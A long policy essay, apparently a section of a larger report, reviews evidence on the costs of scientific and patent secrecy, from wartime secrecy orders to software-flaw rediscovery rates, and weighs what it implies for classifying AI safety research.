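A firm whose wartime patent applications in a field all became secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm that had hardly any secret applications there. The gap was 30 points in 1951–55 and still about 25 in 1956–60, well over a decade after the orders had ended. Among firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was 67 points at first and still 40 in the late 1950s. Contractors, who had the government as a customer, showed no clear change.

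The effect may have lasted so long because firms that had moved their laboratories and staff to a new subject would have had to pay to move back. The peacetime secrecy law of 1951 may also have kept firms wary. Patent records can't show whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks at least some stopped inventing, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets most easily but changed the least.

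The direction of the estimated effects is more convincing than their exact sizes. A firm that filed only one patent application in a field during the war counts as 100% affected if officials ordered that application kept secret, and such a firm may have been about to leave the field anyway. However, the more heavily affected firms had not been pulling out before the war.

Some of the harm to firms was commercial. The cash register maker NCR risked losing its British rights to an invention because the American order forbade it to pursue its application there. Gross also searched five catalogues that the chemical company Du Pont published between 1938 and the mid-1950s for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Each catalogue contained about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret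 patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogues cover only one company, and customers may have been able to buy something similar from another supplier.

Unusually, Gross also tests whether secrecy worked. He tracked new words from the titles of wartime patents in the text of open patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. His examples from secret patents include "radar" and "penicillin." Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than the rest. Their use then jumped and stayed high, while words from patents that officials had reviewed and left open showed no such jump.

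He concludes that the orders kept the technology out of public view. They probably helped, but ordinary military classification was in force at the same time and accounts for some of the effect. Part of the jump may also come from peacetime industries taking up wartime inventions. A count of words in American patents and published books can't show what German engineers had worked out for themselves or what Soviet spies had sent home.

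### Secrecy orders in peacetime

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied secrecy orders on patent applications filed between 1982 and 2000, which avoids the unusual research conditions of the war. It compared secrecy with openness, whereas Gross compared longer and shorter periods of secrecy.

Because nobody can cite a patent they haven't seen, De Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at citations to the earlier inventions that secret patents improved on. They found 505 published inventions that had led to an improvement officials kept secret for at least three years, and matched them with 1,244 whose improvements became public. The two groups were in the same fields, dated from the same years and had the same number of citations up to the secrecy order. If secrecy had no effect, inventions in both groups should have gone on attracting citations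 at the same rate.

While the secrecy order lasted, inventions with a secret improvement received about 1.35 fewer citations each, a fall of about 41% against an average of 3.3, though another statistical method gives 29%. Five years after publication, the gap had grown to about 2.5 citations. These fields did not catch up during the period studied, a more pessimistic result than Gross's finding that the difference faded.

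Citations could also have fallen because companies in sensitive fields kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, or received secrecy orders of their own. To test this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked separately at citations from companies that did no research for the Defense Department. Those fell too, and by a larger proportion. They also found no effect from orders that lasted less than a year, as expected, since the patent office took at least that long to publish anything.

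The matching is careful, but it can't guarantee that the two groups had equal prospects. Officials may have tended to pick improvements for secrecy in lines of work that were becoming purely military and would have attracted less civilian interest anyway. The matching was also so strict that the main result depends on only 297 secret patents. Like the released papers on cryptography, the sample includes only secrets that officials eventually chose to release.

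### What happened when patents became public sooner

Until 2000 the United States published a patent application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. It never published applications that failed, so other inventors could not learn from them. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, a 1999 law required the patent office to publish them after 18 months, unless the inventor gave up on foreign patents and asked for secrecy. Congress wanted to stop American companies from wasting money on research that someone else had already done.

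Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used the change as an experiment. They studied 316,563 American patents whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office for the same invention. Europe had always published after 18 months, so the European version of each patent shows what would have happened without the new law. The 2022 paper estimated the average gain in speed at about two years, which Hegde and colleagues (2023) lowered to about a year and a half in the final version.

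The American patents received 14.7% more citations than their European twins in the ten years after publication, and their first citation came about a quarter sooner. This probably understates the effect, because anyone who looked could already read the European version. The effects were larger when Hegde and colleagues instead used Japanese twins, which few Americans could read.

To study duplicated work, they measured how closely each patent resembled those that other organisations filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. They based the measure on the patent office's labels for types of technology. Patents with identical labels score 1, and patents with none in common score 0. A patent labelled half batteries and half motors scores 0.5 against one labelled half batteries and half pumps. After the law, similarity fell by 2.1% among the closest patents and rose by as much as 12% among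 moderately related ones. Inventors seem to have avoided repeating rivals' work and borrowed more from moderately related work.

Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer of them discovered too late that someone else had already made the same invention. The abandonment rate fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, from 24.7%. This estimate is less reliable than the others because Hegde and colleagues could not use the European twins for it. They had to compare applications from before and after the law, and the dot-com crash happened during that period.

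The labels are a crude guide to duplication, since two different batteries can share a label. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) uses a better measure. When an examiner rejects part of an application because an earlier patent already covers it, the examiner names that patent, so Lück and colleagues could count how many later applications each patent had blocked in part. They compared patents filed in the month before the law took effect with those filed in the month after. The later patents, which the patent office generally published sooner, blocked about 10% to 13% fewer claims in the United States and about 5% to 10% fewer in Europe. Other comparisons gave somewhat smaller reductions. They found no change for patents whose owners had chosen to keep them secret until they were granted.

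A rejected claim doesn't necessarily mean a wasted experiment, and some inventors may have done the same research as before, read the earlier patent, and had their lawyers write the application differently. Lück and colleagues estimate that even if this was all that happened, the law saved lawyers, inventors and examiners roughly five million hours of work over nine years. If companies did redirect their research, the savings would be in the billions of dollars a year.

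Publishing up to two years sooner removed only about a tenth of the collisions, so most inventors who ran into an earlier patent would have done so under either rule. Perhaps they hadn't read the earlier patent, or had finished their research before it came out. Even with earlier publication, an inventor could work for eighteen months without knowing what a competitor had done.

### Scientists cut off from the best research

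Patents cover only what somebody hopes to sell, so the best evidence on basic science comes from the First World War, which split the world's scientists into two camps. Each camp received the other's journals very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, scientists in the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger date this isolation to 1914–1926.

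Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After World War I began, the share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. It is more likely that scientists hadn't seen the new papers than that they refused to cite them out of patriotism, because they continued to cite the enemy's work from before the war.

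Iaria and colleagues measured the harm by comparing scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work with scientists who had depended on their own country's. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on research from the other camp, while American biologists relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

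Losing access to the best papers did the most damage. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more than the rest. This matters for classification because the wartime patent reviewers picked inventions that would otherwise have been among the most cited, and officials classifying AI research would probably also pick the results that other researchers most want to read.

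War disrupts science in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas, and when they accounted for how badly each country had suffered. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were not dying at an unusual rate. But the war cut off letters, visits and conferences as well as journals, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from missing papers alone.

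The human genome provides a cleaner case. Around 2000, the company Celera raced a public project to sequence human DNA. Celera shared its data only under contracts that barred academics from passing the data on and required companies to pay. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which took up to two years. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with genes that were public from the start. Scientists and companies did about 20% to 30% less research and product development on Celera's genes, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

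Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, especially if the public project had sequenced the interesting ones first. Williams tried to rule this out by also following the same genes before and after they became public. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found that gene patents had no important effect on follow-on research. A patent discloses the gene publicly, while Celera's contracts limited who could see and share the data. This difference suggests that restricted access did more harm than ownership.

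### When early sharing puts people off

Twenty-six Nobel laureates objected to the 1999 law, writing to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle new ideas, because competitors could copy an invention before its owner had a patent. Some companies evidently agreed. Lück and colleagues noticed that Nintendo filed 33 patent applications in the two months around the date the new rule took effect, 29 of them on the last day before it. About 9% of successful applicants later chose to keep their applications secret until their patents were granted.

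The laureates' fear doesn't seem to have come true. Hegde and colleagues found that companies whose inventions became public about 16 months sooner increased their research spending by 4%. But these companies could expect to get a patent eventually, and the law let them claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant. Hegde and colleagues also found signs that people were patenting smaller advances. Owners became less likely to pay the fees to keep their patents in force, and the patents drew on a narrower range of earlier work.

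An experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani shows the incentive problem more clearly. They ran a programming contest on a computational biology problem and divided 733 programmers into separate groups. In some groups, contestants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while in others all solutions stayed secret until the end. Because the groups faced the same problem, differences between them should come from the disclosure rule, an advantage over every other study here.

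Early sharing led fewer people to take part, and those who did put in less effort, presumably because a rival could copy a good idea and win with it. The average solution was still better, since contestants concentrated on the approaches that were already working. Under secrecy they tried a wider variety of methods, but many of those did badly.

Sharing early achieved more with less work, but it narrowed the search. That is worth accepting if someone has already found the right approach, but not if everyone is improving the wrong one. The secret fusion programmes similarly benefited from a wider search when they produced three kinds of ring. But a contest that lasts a couple of weeks, with small prizes and a score for every solution, differs greatly from a research field where nobody knows for years who was right.

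### How far this applies to AI safety research

The wartime firms probably left their fields mainly because secrecy orders denied them patents. AI safety researchers seldom rely on patents, so losing them would matter much less, and a company could keep using a classified alignment method in its own products. The percentages of firms that left a field therefore shouldn't be applied to AI companies.

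They may be a better guide to how universities and small research groups would react. Academics are rewarded for publishing papers that other people read, and a doctoral student who can't publish for three years may not get a job. If the government started classifying interpretability results, students would have good reason to choose another subject before any order reached them. Gross likewise found that the firms that left were small and had no government contract, while the large contractors carried on.

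The studies of follow-on research apply better to AI safety research, because they are about people who couldn't see a result. Most of their estimates put the reduction in follow-on work between 15% and 40%. A wait of two and a half years was tolerable for a new kind of radio valve. If anything, the same delay would do more harm in AI, because a finding about how a particular language model deceives its users may by then concern a model that nobody runs any more.

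Citations are a worse measure of value for safety research than for radar research. An engineer who reads about the insecure-code effect and screens her company's training data has made good use of the finding, but she is unlikely to publish anything that cites it. For some findings, less follow-on research is also the aim. If a new method of breaking into hospital computers attracted 30% fewer follow-up studies, some better attacks would go undeveloped, whereas the same reduction for Betley and colleagues' result would have left developers knowing less about how to prevent the insecure-code effect.

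None of these researchers measured the harm that secrecy prevented. Gross comes closest, but he shows only that new terms stayed out of print. Nobody has estimated how many more ships or aircraft the Allies would have lost if Germany had been able to read the radar patents. Secrecy might have been worth even a 40% loss of follow-on research for some of the patents, but it almost certainly wasn't for the least sensitive of the 11,000.

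Some of the loss came from how officials ran the system, and a scheme for AI could avoid it. The contractors who could ask permission to share their secret inventions showed no measurable loss of follow-on work, though they differed from other firms in many ways. An agency that classified a safety finding could likewise let its discoverers show it to named researchers at other laboratories. It could also reverse the wartime rule that made orders easier to impose than to lift. For example, an order on an AI finding could expire after six months unless every agency voted to renew it, so that cautious officials would no longer keep everything secret by default.

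## What official inquiries concluded about secret science

In 1970, 1982 and 1997, official US panels whose members had security clearances examined the secrecy system, and each argued for less secrecy than the government was practising or planning. Unlike the economists who studied secrecy orders, the panels could read secret files, so they knew far more about what there was to protect. However, they measured very little, while the economists could count later patents.

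### The task force of 1970

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, set up a Task Force on Secrecy in late 1969 under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its members included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and Alexander Flax, who had recently run American spy satellites for an agency whose existence was secret. The task force consulted the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and the admirals responsible for nuclear submarines and their missiles.

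The Pentagon asked the task force how long classified information could be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies. The task force answered that "one may guess" tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and that nobody should rely on keeping vital information secret for more than one year. It gave no calculation for either number, but Seitz restated the guess in his covering memo as a finding that secrets were unlikely to last five years and might well last only one.

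The one-year figure makes more sense as planning advice than as an estimate. The idea of public-key encryption stayed inside GCHQ for more than six years, and IBM's attack on ciphers stayed secret for sixteen. But it is safer to plan on one year, because an army loses little if a secret lasts longer than expected and could be in serious trouble if it counts on ten years and the secret gets out after two.

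The task force's main example was the hydrogen bomb. It wrote that neither Britain nor China was long delayed in building one, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Britain succeeded in 1957, five years after the first American test. China succeeded in 1967, fifteen years after the American test but less than three years after its own first atomic bomb. Judge Warren considered much the same history in the *Progressive* case and concluded that the knowledge was hard to get. The dates alone can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show when each country started trying to build a hydrogen bomb.

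The task force argued that classification often does more to keep information from friends than from enemies, who are willing to spy. It said that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on nuclear reactors sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. These fields were also receiving a lot of money at the time, and the task force did not try to separate the effect of funding from the effect of openness.

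The task force recommended cutting classified technical information by perhaps 90%. Research and most early development would be open, and secrecy would mainly cover blueprints and manufacturing techniques. Officials would have to justify each classification in writing and set an expiry date, usually one to five years away. Under the rules at the time, a Top Secret technical document could take twelve years to become public. Weaknesses in weapons already in service would stay secret until fixed, but the task force warned that this secrecy must not stop people from noticing or fixing them.

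Some members wanted to go further and abolish secrecy, even if the Soviet Union kept its own. The task force thought the country might gain more than it lost from this, but considered it impractical at the time.

Research is harder to separate from blueprints in AI. In 1970, turning a physics paper into a weapon usually took years of engineering, whereas a programmer can sometimes turn a paper about training language models into working code within days.

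### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

By 1982, Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and some wanted to control unclassified papers and scientific meetings. The National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's terms of reference listed artificial intelligence among the fields it might examine.

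According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), all 19 members of the panel that wrote it could see classified information. They received three secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, and six members with the highest clearances attended two more. Twelve members came from universities, which had the most to lose from new controls. The others included William Perry, who had recently run the Pentagon's research, and a former director of the NSA.

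The panel found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. This is the most factual conclusion in any of the inquiries, since the agencies had evidence of where the Soviets got their technology. But outsiders could not check it because the supporting intelligence was in a classified version of the report. The panel also warned that universities could become a better target as they moved into applied work. It was most concerned about the tacit knowledge that visitors gain by working on a project for a long time.

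The National Academy of Sciences panel recommended no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all of four conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science quickly leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
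- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that also has it protects it equally well.

Betley and colleagues' discovery about insecure code would fail the last condition, because researchers in many countries could make the same discovery. A new way of breaking into servers might meet all four conditions if it were found with a model that only one American company has.

For research that met the conditions but did not need classifying, the panel proposed letting the government see a manuscript when the author submitted it to a journal. Officials would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would decide whether to publish. The panel also wanted the government to keep count of such restrictions. It preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research, to security by secrecy.

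President Reagan responded in September 1985 with a simpler policy that left out the panel's 60-day reviews. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, applies to fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If the federal government funds such research at a university or laboratory, it must either classify the work or leave it unrestricted. Agencies are supposed to decide before they award the money.

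A *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the directive as a milestone. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned of a loophole, since the ban on other restrictions does not apply where a statute provides for them. Export controls like those Daniel Bernstein later challenged rest on statutes.

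NSDD-189 protects less AI safety research than it may seem to. It covers a professor with a federal grant to study how models represent facts, but not a company that pays for its own research. It also excludes proprietary research, whose results companies usually keep private.

### The Moynihan Commission

Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) after the Cold War. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, chaired it, and Larry Combest, a Republican congressman, was vice chairman. The other ten members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms and John Deutch, who had served on the Corson panel and later run the CIA.

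The commission studied government secrecy as a whole, so it said less about science than the earlier panels did. Its *Overview* says that it did not examine invention secrecy or export controls except where they bore directly on government secrets. The commission's main contribution was an account of why officials classify too much. In the *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan argued that secrecy is a form of regulation in which citizens don't know what they are forbidden to learn. Other regulations meet opposition from the people they burden, but someone who loses two years repeating a secret experiment may never learn that it had already been done.

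The commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* estimated that officials made 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995, and that government vaults held more than 1.5 billion pages that were over 25 years old and still classified. These figures don't measure how much of that material should have been secret.

The commission proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt. Secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency certified that a risk remained, and after 30 years in nearly all cases. A new centre would coordinate declassification.

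The commission noted that many earlier reviews had little impact. Its members in Congress introduced the law as a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress never passed it. President Obama's 2009 order on classification adopted the rule about doubt and created the centre. But a president can change such an order without asking Congress, which was one of the commission's reasons for wanting a law.

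### Quist's catalogue of harms

Arvin Quist, a classification specialist at Oak Ridge, the nuclear complex in Tennessee, compiled the fullest list of the ways in which secrecy harms science. Quist (2002), in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, starts with duplicated work and delay, and adds several less obvious problems:

- **Lost connections between fields.** A result from one subject can solve a problem in another, but only if someone in the second subject hears about it.
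- **Less conversation.** In open laboratories, a few well-connected people pick up news from outside and pass it on to colleagues. Secret laboratories rely more on written reports, because people can't talk freely even to cleared colleagues who work on something else.
- **Weak review.** Few people may read a secret report, and perhaps none of them is an expert on its subject.
- **Lower motivation and harder recruitment.** Scientists want the respect of other scientists, and people who can't publish have trouble earning it.

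One of his examples is the British navy's choice of a gun-aiming system in 1912–13. Secrecy limited who could compare the options, and the navy picked the worse one. That choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

Quist worked inside the system and supported classifying some things. He points out that secrecy is sometimes meant to cause duplicated work, since an enemy who has to repeat an experiment spends time and money. He notes that the Manhattan Project did excellent work in strict compartments, and suggests this was possible because most of the Allies' leading experts were inside it. A secret AI project that hired most of the field might avoid some of these problems, but the researchers left outside would be worse off.

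Quist's figures cover only the cost of administering secrecy. The government and its contractors spent about $5.2 billion on this in fiscal 2000. By one estimate, security accounts for up to half the cost of a classified development project. Quist lists duplicated research as another cost, but says that nobody has measured it well.

Quist's catalogue draws partly on the inquiries. He takes the claim about microwaves and computing from the 1970 task force, along with its observation that secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the best people, and he quotes the Corson panel on why science needs open communication. The agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. The task force also did not consider how much of the recruitment problem came from the Vietnam War, which had turned many academics against military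 work.

Experts can also repeat a mistake for decades. Quist cites the graphite story as a case where secrecy worked, but Park and colleagues later rejected that interpretation.

### The bird flu papers

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, officials again considered restricting unclassified research. In a statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, the presidents of the three national academies replied that the country needed "clarity in the distinctions between classified and unclassified research". A clear distinction helps scientists plan, but it doesn't provide for a finding that some people need urgently and others should not have.

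In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers of this kind. They had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Health officials wanted to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses, but the same information might help someone make a dangerous virus.

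The American government had paid for the research but had not classified it. It asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts with no power to stop publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the work. The government agreed and said it would set up a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them.

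No system existed for sharing the papers only with approved recipients, and officials could not create a workable one in time. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, including those where the virus was killing people, and stop the recipients from passing the papers on. American law made this harder. The public might be able to obtain papers held by the government through freedom of information requests. A restricted paper might also need an export licence before anyone could send it to a foreign laboratory, although published research is exempt.

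In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of experts, most of them flu researchers, favored publishing the full papers later over publishing partial versions soon. The biosecurity board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm, and it had heard new evidence that the details could help health officials track the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board's first recommendation.

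The board might have reversed itself even with a good channel for limited sharing, because the papers and the evidence had changed. Without one, though, the details could go only to everyone or to almost no one. The secrecy was also weak from the start, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and virologists could learn from the public argument that such a virus was possible.

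### Arrangements between open and secret

Software security researchers have the kind of channel that the flu researchers lacked. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how disclosure practices in software security developed. Some researchers used to publish every flaw immediately, which warned users but also showed attackers what to exploit before a fix existed. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. Many researchers set a deadline, so a developer can't keep the flaw secret forever by doing nothing. Google's Project Zero team, for example, adopted a 90-day deadline.

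Coordinated disclosure keeps delay short and prevents lost knowledge, because the finding becomes public and other developers can learn from it. An attacker may still find the flaw before the deadline. Coordinated disclosure also depends on someone being able to fix the problem, and nobody could have issued a patch for bird flu. An AI company can retrain a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't make people replace copies they have already downloaded.

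Outside reviewers with clearances can catch errors that insiders miss. The Corson panel, for example, read secret intelligence and published its conclusions, and there are proposals to have outsiders assess the American government's tests of AI models. A reviewer who knows the open literature may also notice that a secret project is repeating published work. But people without clearances still have to wait for the research or repeat it, and they have to trust the reviewers' account of what they saw. There may also be too few good reviewers. The 1970 task force pointed out that secret projects in the Second World War could draw on most of the country's best scientists, who were working on defence full time, and that this was no longer true in peacetime.

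Automatic expiry limits how long secrecy can delay research, and it puts the work on officials who want to keep a secret rather than on those who want to release one. It also saves money. Quist reports that the Army spent about 40 cents a page on reviewing old documents in 1999. At that rate, reviewing the 1.5 billion pages in the vaults would have cost $600 million, whereas releasing documents in bulk cost less than a cent a page.

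Letting classification expire does not prevent duplicated work before the expiry date or recover knowledge already lost by then. The Moynihan Commission's ten-year period would be far too long for most AI findings, and even the 1970 task force's one-year minimum could outlast the usefulness of some.

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a set of choices for AI safety research in July 2026. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out four levels of disclosure:

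- **Public:** researchers release their code, evaluation methods and overall results, along with whatever data the law allows.
- **Public with redactions:** they remove the details that would help someone misuse the work, and record why.
- **Controlled access:** they give sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who agree to conditions and try to repeat or break the result.
- **Delayed release:** they announce at once that they are withholding something and why, and release it when the risk has fallen or a remedy exists.

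Suppose a laboratory finds the internal signal that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. With redactions, it could publish evidence that the signal exists but leave out how to locate it, so people who only need the conclusion would get it sooner. Under controlled access, it could show a few other laboratories how to find the signal. Those laboratories could check the result and wouldn't have to repeat the search, but everyone else would. With a delayed release, other laboratories would at least know whom to ask.

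Navaie also proposes a committee to approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an expert from outside the organisation, although a company could sometimes use its own safety staff instead. Before approving a restriction, the committee would have to record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder measure would work, which level of restriction it chose, and when it would reconsider.

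A public log would list each restriction and the people who approved it. Outsiders could use the log to challenge a company that hides embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. But rivals could also learn from it where to look, as they did from the missing fission papers. The ladder is only a proposal, and it could not legally stop another group from publishing the same finding.

Controlled access also depends on people willing to check others' work. In a pilot study, Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers are too few to describe the field, and Navaie was the only person who assessed them. But if researchers seldom check results that anyone can read, a laboratory may have trouble finding vetted outsiders to check its secret ones.

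## How fast hidden findings are found again, and when hiding them helps

In 1970, advisers to the Pentagon guessed that a tightly held secret might last five years. Researchers have since tried to measure how often people independently make the same discovery, and how much later the second discovery comes.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent rediscovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries look unique only because other scientists who were close to the same result dropped the work when they read about it. If so, hiding a finding usually delays others only briefly. But Merton collected discoveries that several people were known to have made, and such a collection can't show how often rediscovery happens or how soon. Measuring that requires a set of findings that includes ones nobody repeated.

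### Counting software flaws

The best sets of this kind are lists of software flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. Intelligence agencies collect flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and use them to break into computers. Whether an agency should warn the maker depends partly on how soon a criminal or a foreign government would find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private research group's collection of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Exploits are programs that take advantage of software flaws. By the end of that period, other people had found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws. Ablon and Bogart also went through the collection year by year, removing flaws that had become public, as an agency would. In the median year, outsiders had disclosed 5.76% of the remaining flaws.

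A Harvard team counted duplicate reports instead. When two people separately report the same flaw to a software maker, the maker's records often show it. In July 2017 the team announced that outsiders rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had wrongly counted some duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice. The corrected version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, and finds that 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system.

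The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. The private group wanted flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and about 60% of its collection affected programs whose code outsiders can't read. Herr and colleagues studied programs with published code, and the makers of the main ones pay people to find flaws in them.

The two counts also end at different points. Once a maker releases a fix, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so the Harvard count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. Merton noticed the same problem in science, where publication stops other people from finishing the same work. The 12.7% is therefore not really a yearly rate, and it would probably be higher if the makers had taken longer to release fixes. Both counts also omit anyone who found a flaw and told no one, as a spy or criminal would.

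The gap between the studies is smaller than it looks, because a second calculation by Ablon and Bogart gives a higher rate. They borrowed methods from medical research for estimating how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. For the 127 exploits whose discovery date and current status they knew, they estimated that half would become public within 5.07 years. At a constant rate, that means 12.8% of the exploits still secret become public each year, which is more than double their better-known figure and almost identical to the corrected Harvard one.

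The yearly count is probably lower because it is the median of very uneven years, and because the stock included flaws whose status nobody knew and some that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. The close match with the Harvard figure is partly luck, since the studies count different things. Still, about 13% a year summarizes the evidence from that period better than 5.7%.

### The half-life of a secret

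Suppose outsiders find a result at a constant rate *r*. The chance that it is still hidden after *t* years is then

e^(−*rt*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, applied to secrets instead of atoms. If outsiders find a share *p* of secrets in a year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *p*), and the half-life, the time they take to find half, is 0.693/*r*. For the RAND yearly count, *r* is −ln(0.9424), or 0.059, and the half-life is nearly 12 years.

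| Estimate | Found in a year | *r* | Half-life | Chance still hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly count | 5.76% | 0.059 | 11.7 years | 74% |
| RAND, survival analysis | 12.8% | 0.137 | 5.1 years | 50% |
| Harvard, corrected | 12.7% | 0.136 | 5.1 years | 51% |
| Harvard, first version | 15–20% | 0.163–0.223 | 3.1–4.3 years | 33–44% |

A half-life of five years is close to the Pentagon advisers' guess and still allows for some long-lived secrets. At this rate, about one secret in nine would stay hidden for at least sixteen years, as IBM's attack on ciphers did.

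The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. Ablon and Bogart thought it fitted their data reasonably well, but a quarter of their exploits became public within 1.51 years, when at a constant rate with the same half-life that would have taken 2.1 years. The Harvard data fit a constant rate much less well. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were reported a second time within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. If the first month's pace had continued, about 58% would have been reported again within a year.

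Part of this slowdown appears only because people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, and outsiders find the easy ones first. Suppose an agency holds 100 secrets, and outsiders find each of the 50 easy ones at a rate of 2 a year and each of the 50 hard ones at a rate of 0.05 a year. After one year about 54 are still hidden, and about 48 of those are hard ones. The agency loses 46% of its secrets in the first year and 15% of the remainder in the second.

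An average half-life therefore does little to predict how long a particular finding will stay secret. A finding that has already been secret for two years will probably stay secret for longer after that than a new one will, because it is more likely to have been hard to make. Officials deciding whether to hide a new finding don't yet have that evidence, so they have to judge how hard it was to make.

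### Rediscovery by AI

The 2017 studies describe people searching by hand or with fairly simple automatic tools. AI agents now do much of this work, and they appear to have greatly increased the number of flaws fixed in at least one program, the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux news site, gives figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Until recently, each new version fixed about 500 catalogued security flaws, but version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman hinted that better bug-finding tools were the reason.

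Different researchers also often find the same flaws. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes new rules under which anyone who finds a kernel flaw with AI help must treat it as already public because, the maintainers say, several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day. In November 2026 OpenAI said one of its models had found and patched nearly 1,000 security problems in the kernel. About a third of them were being publicly discussed, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That suggests others had found many of the same flaws, although some of the discussion could have followed OpenAI's reports.

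Cheap models can repeat many of these discoveries. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 flaws that their company's AI system had already found in eight projects. A model got credit only if it identified the same code, cause, method of attack and effect. The best model found 65 flaws in four attempts. Three models found 70 in a combined twelve attempts, for a total of $66, less than a dollar per flaw.

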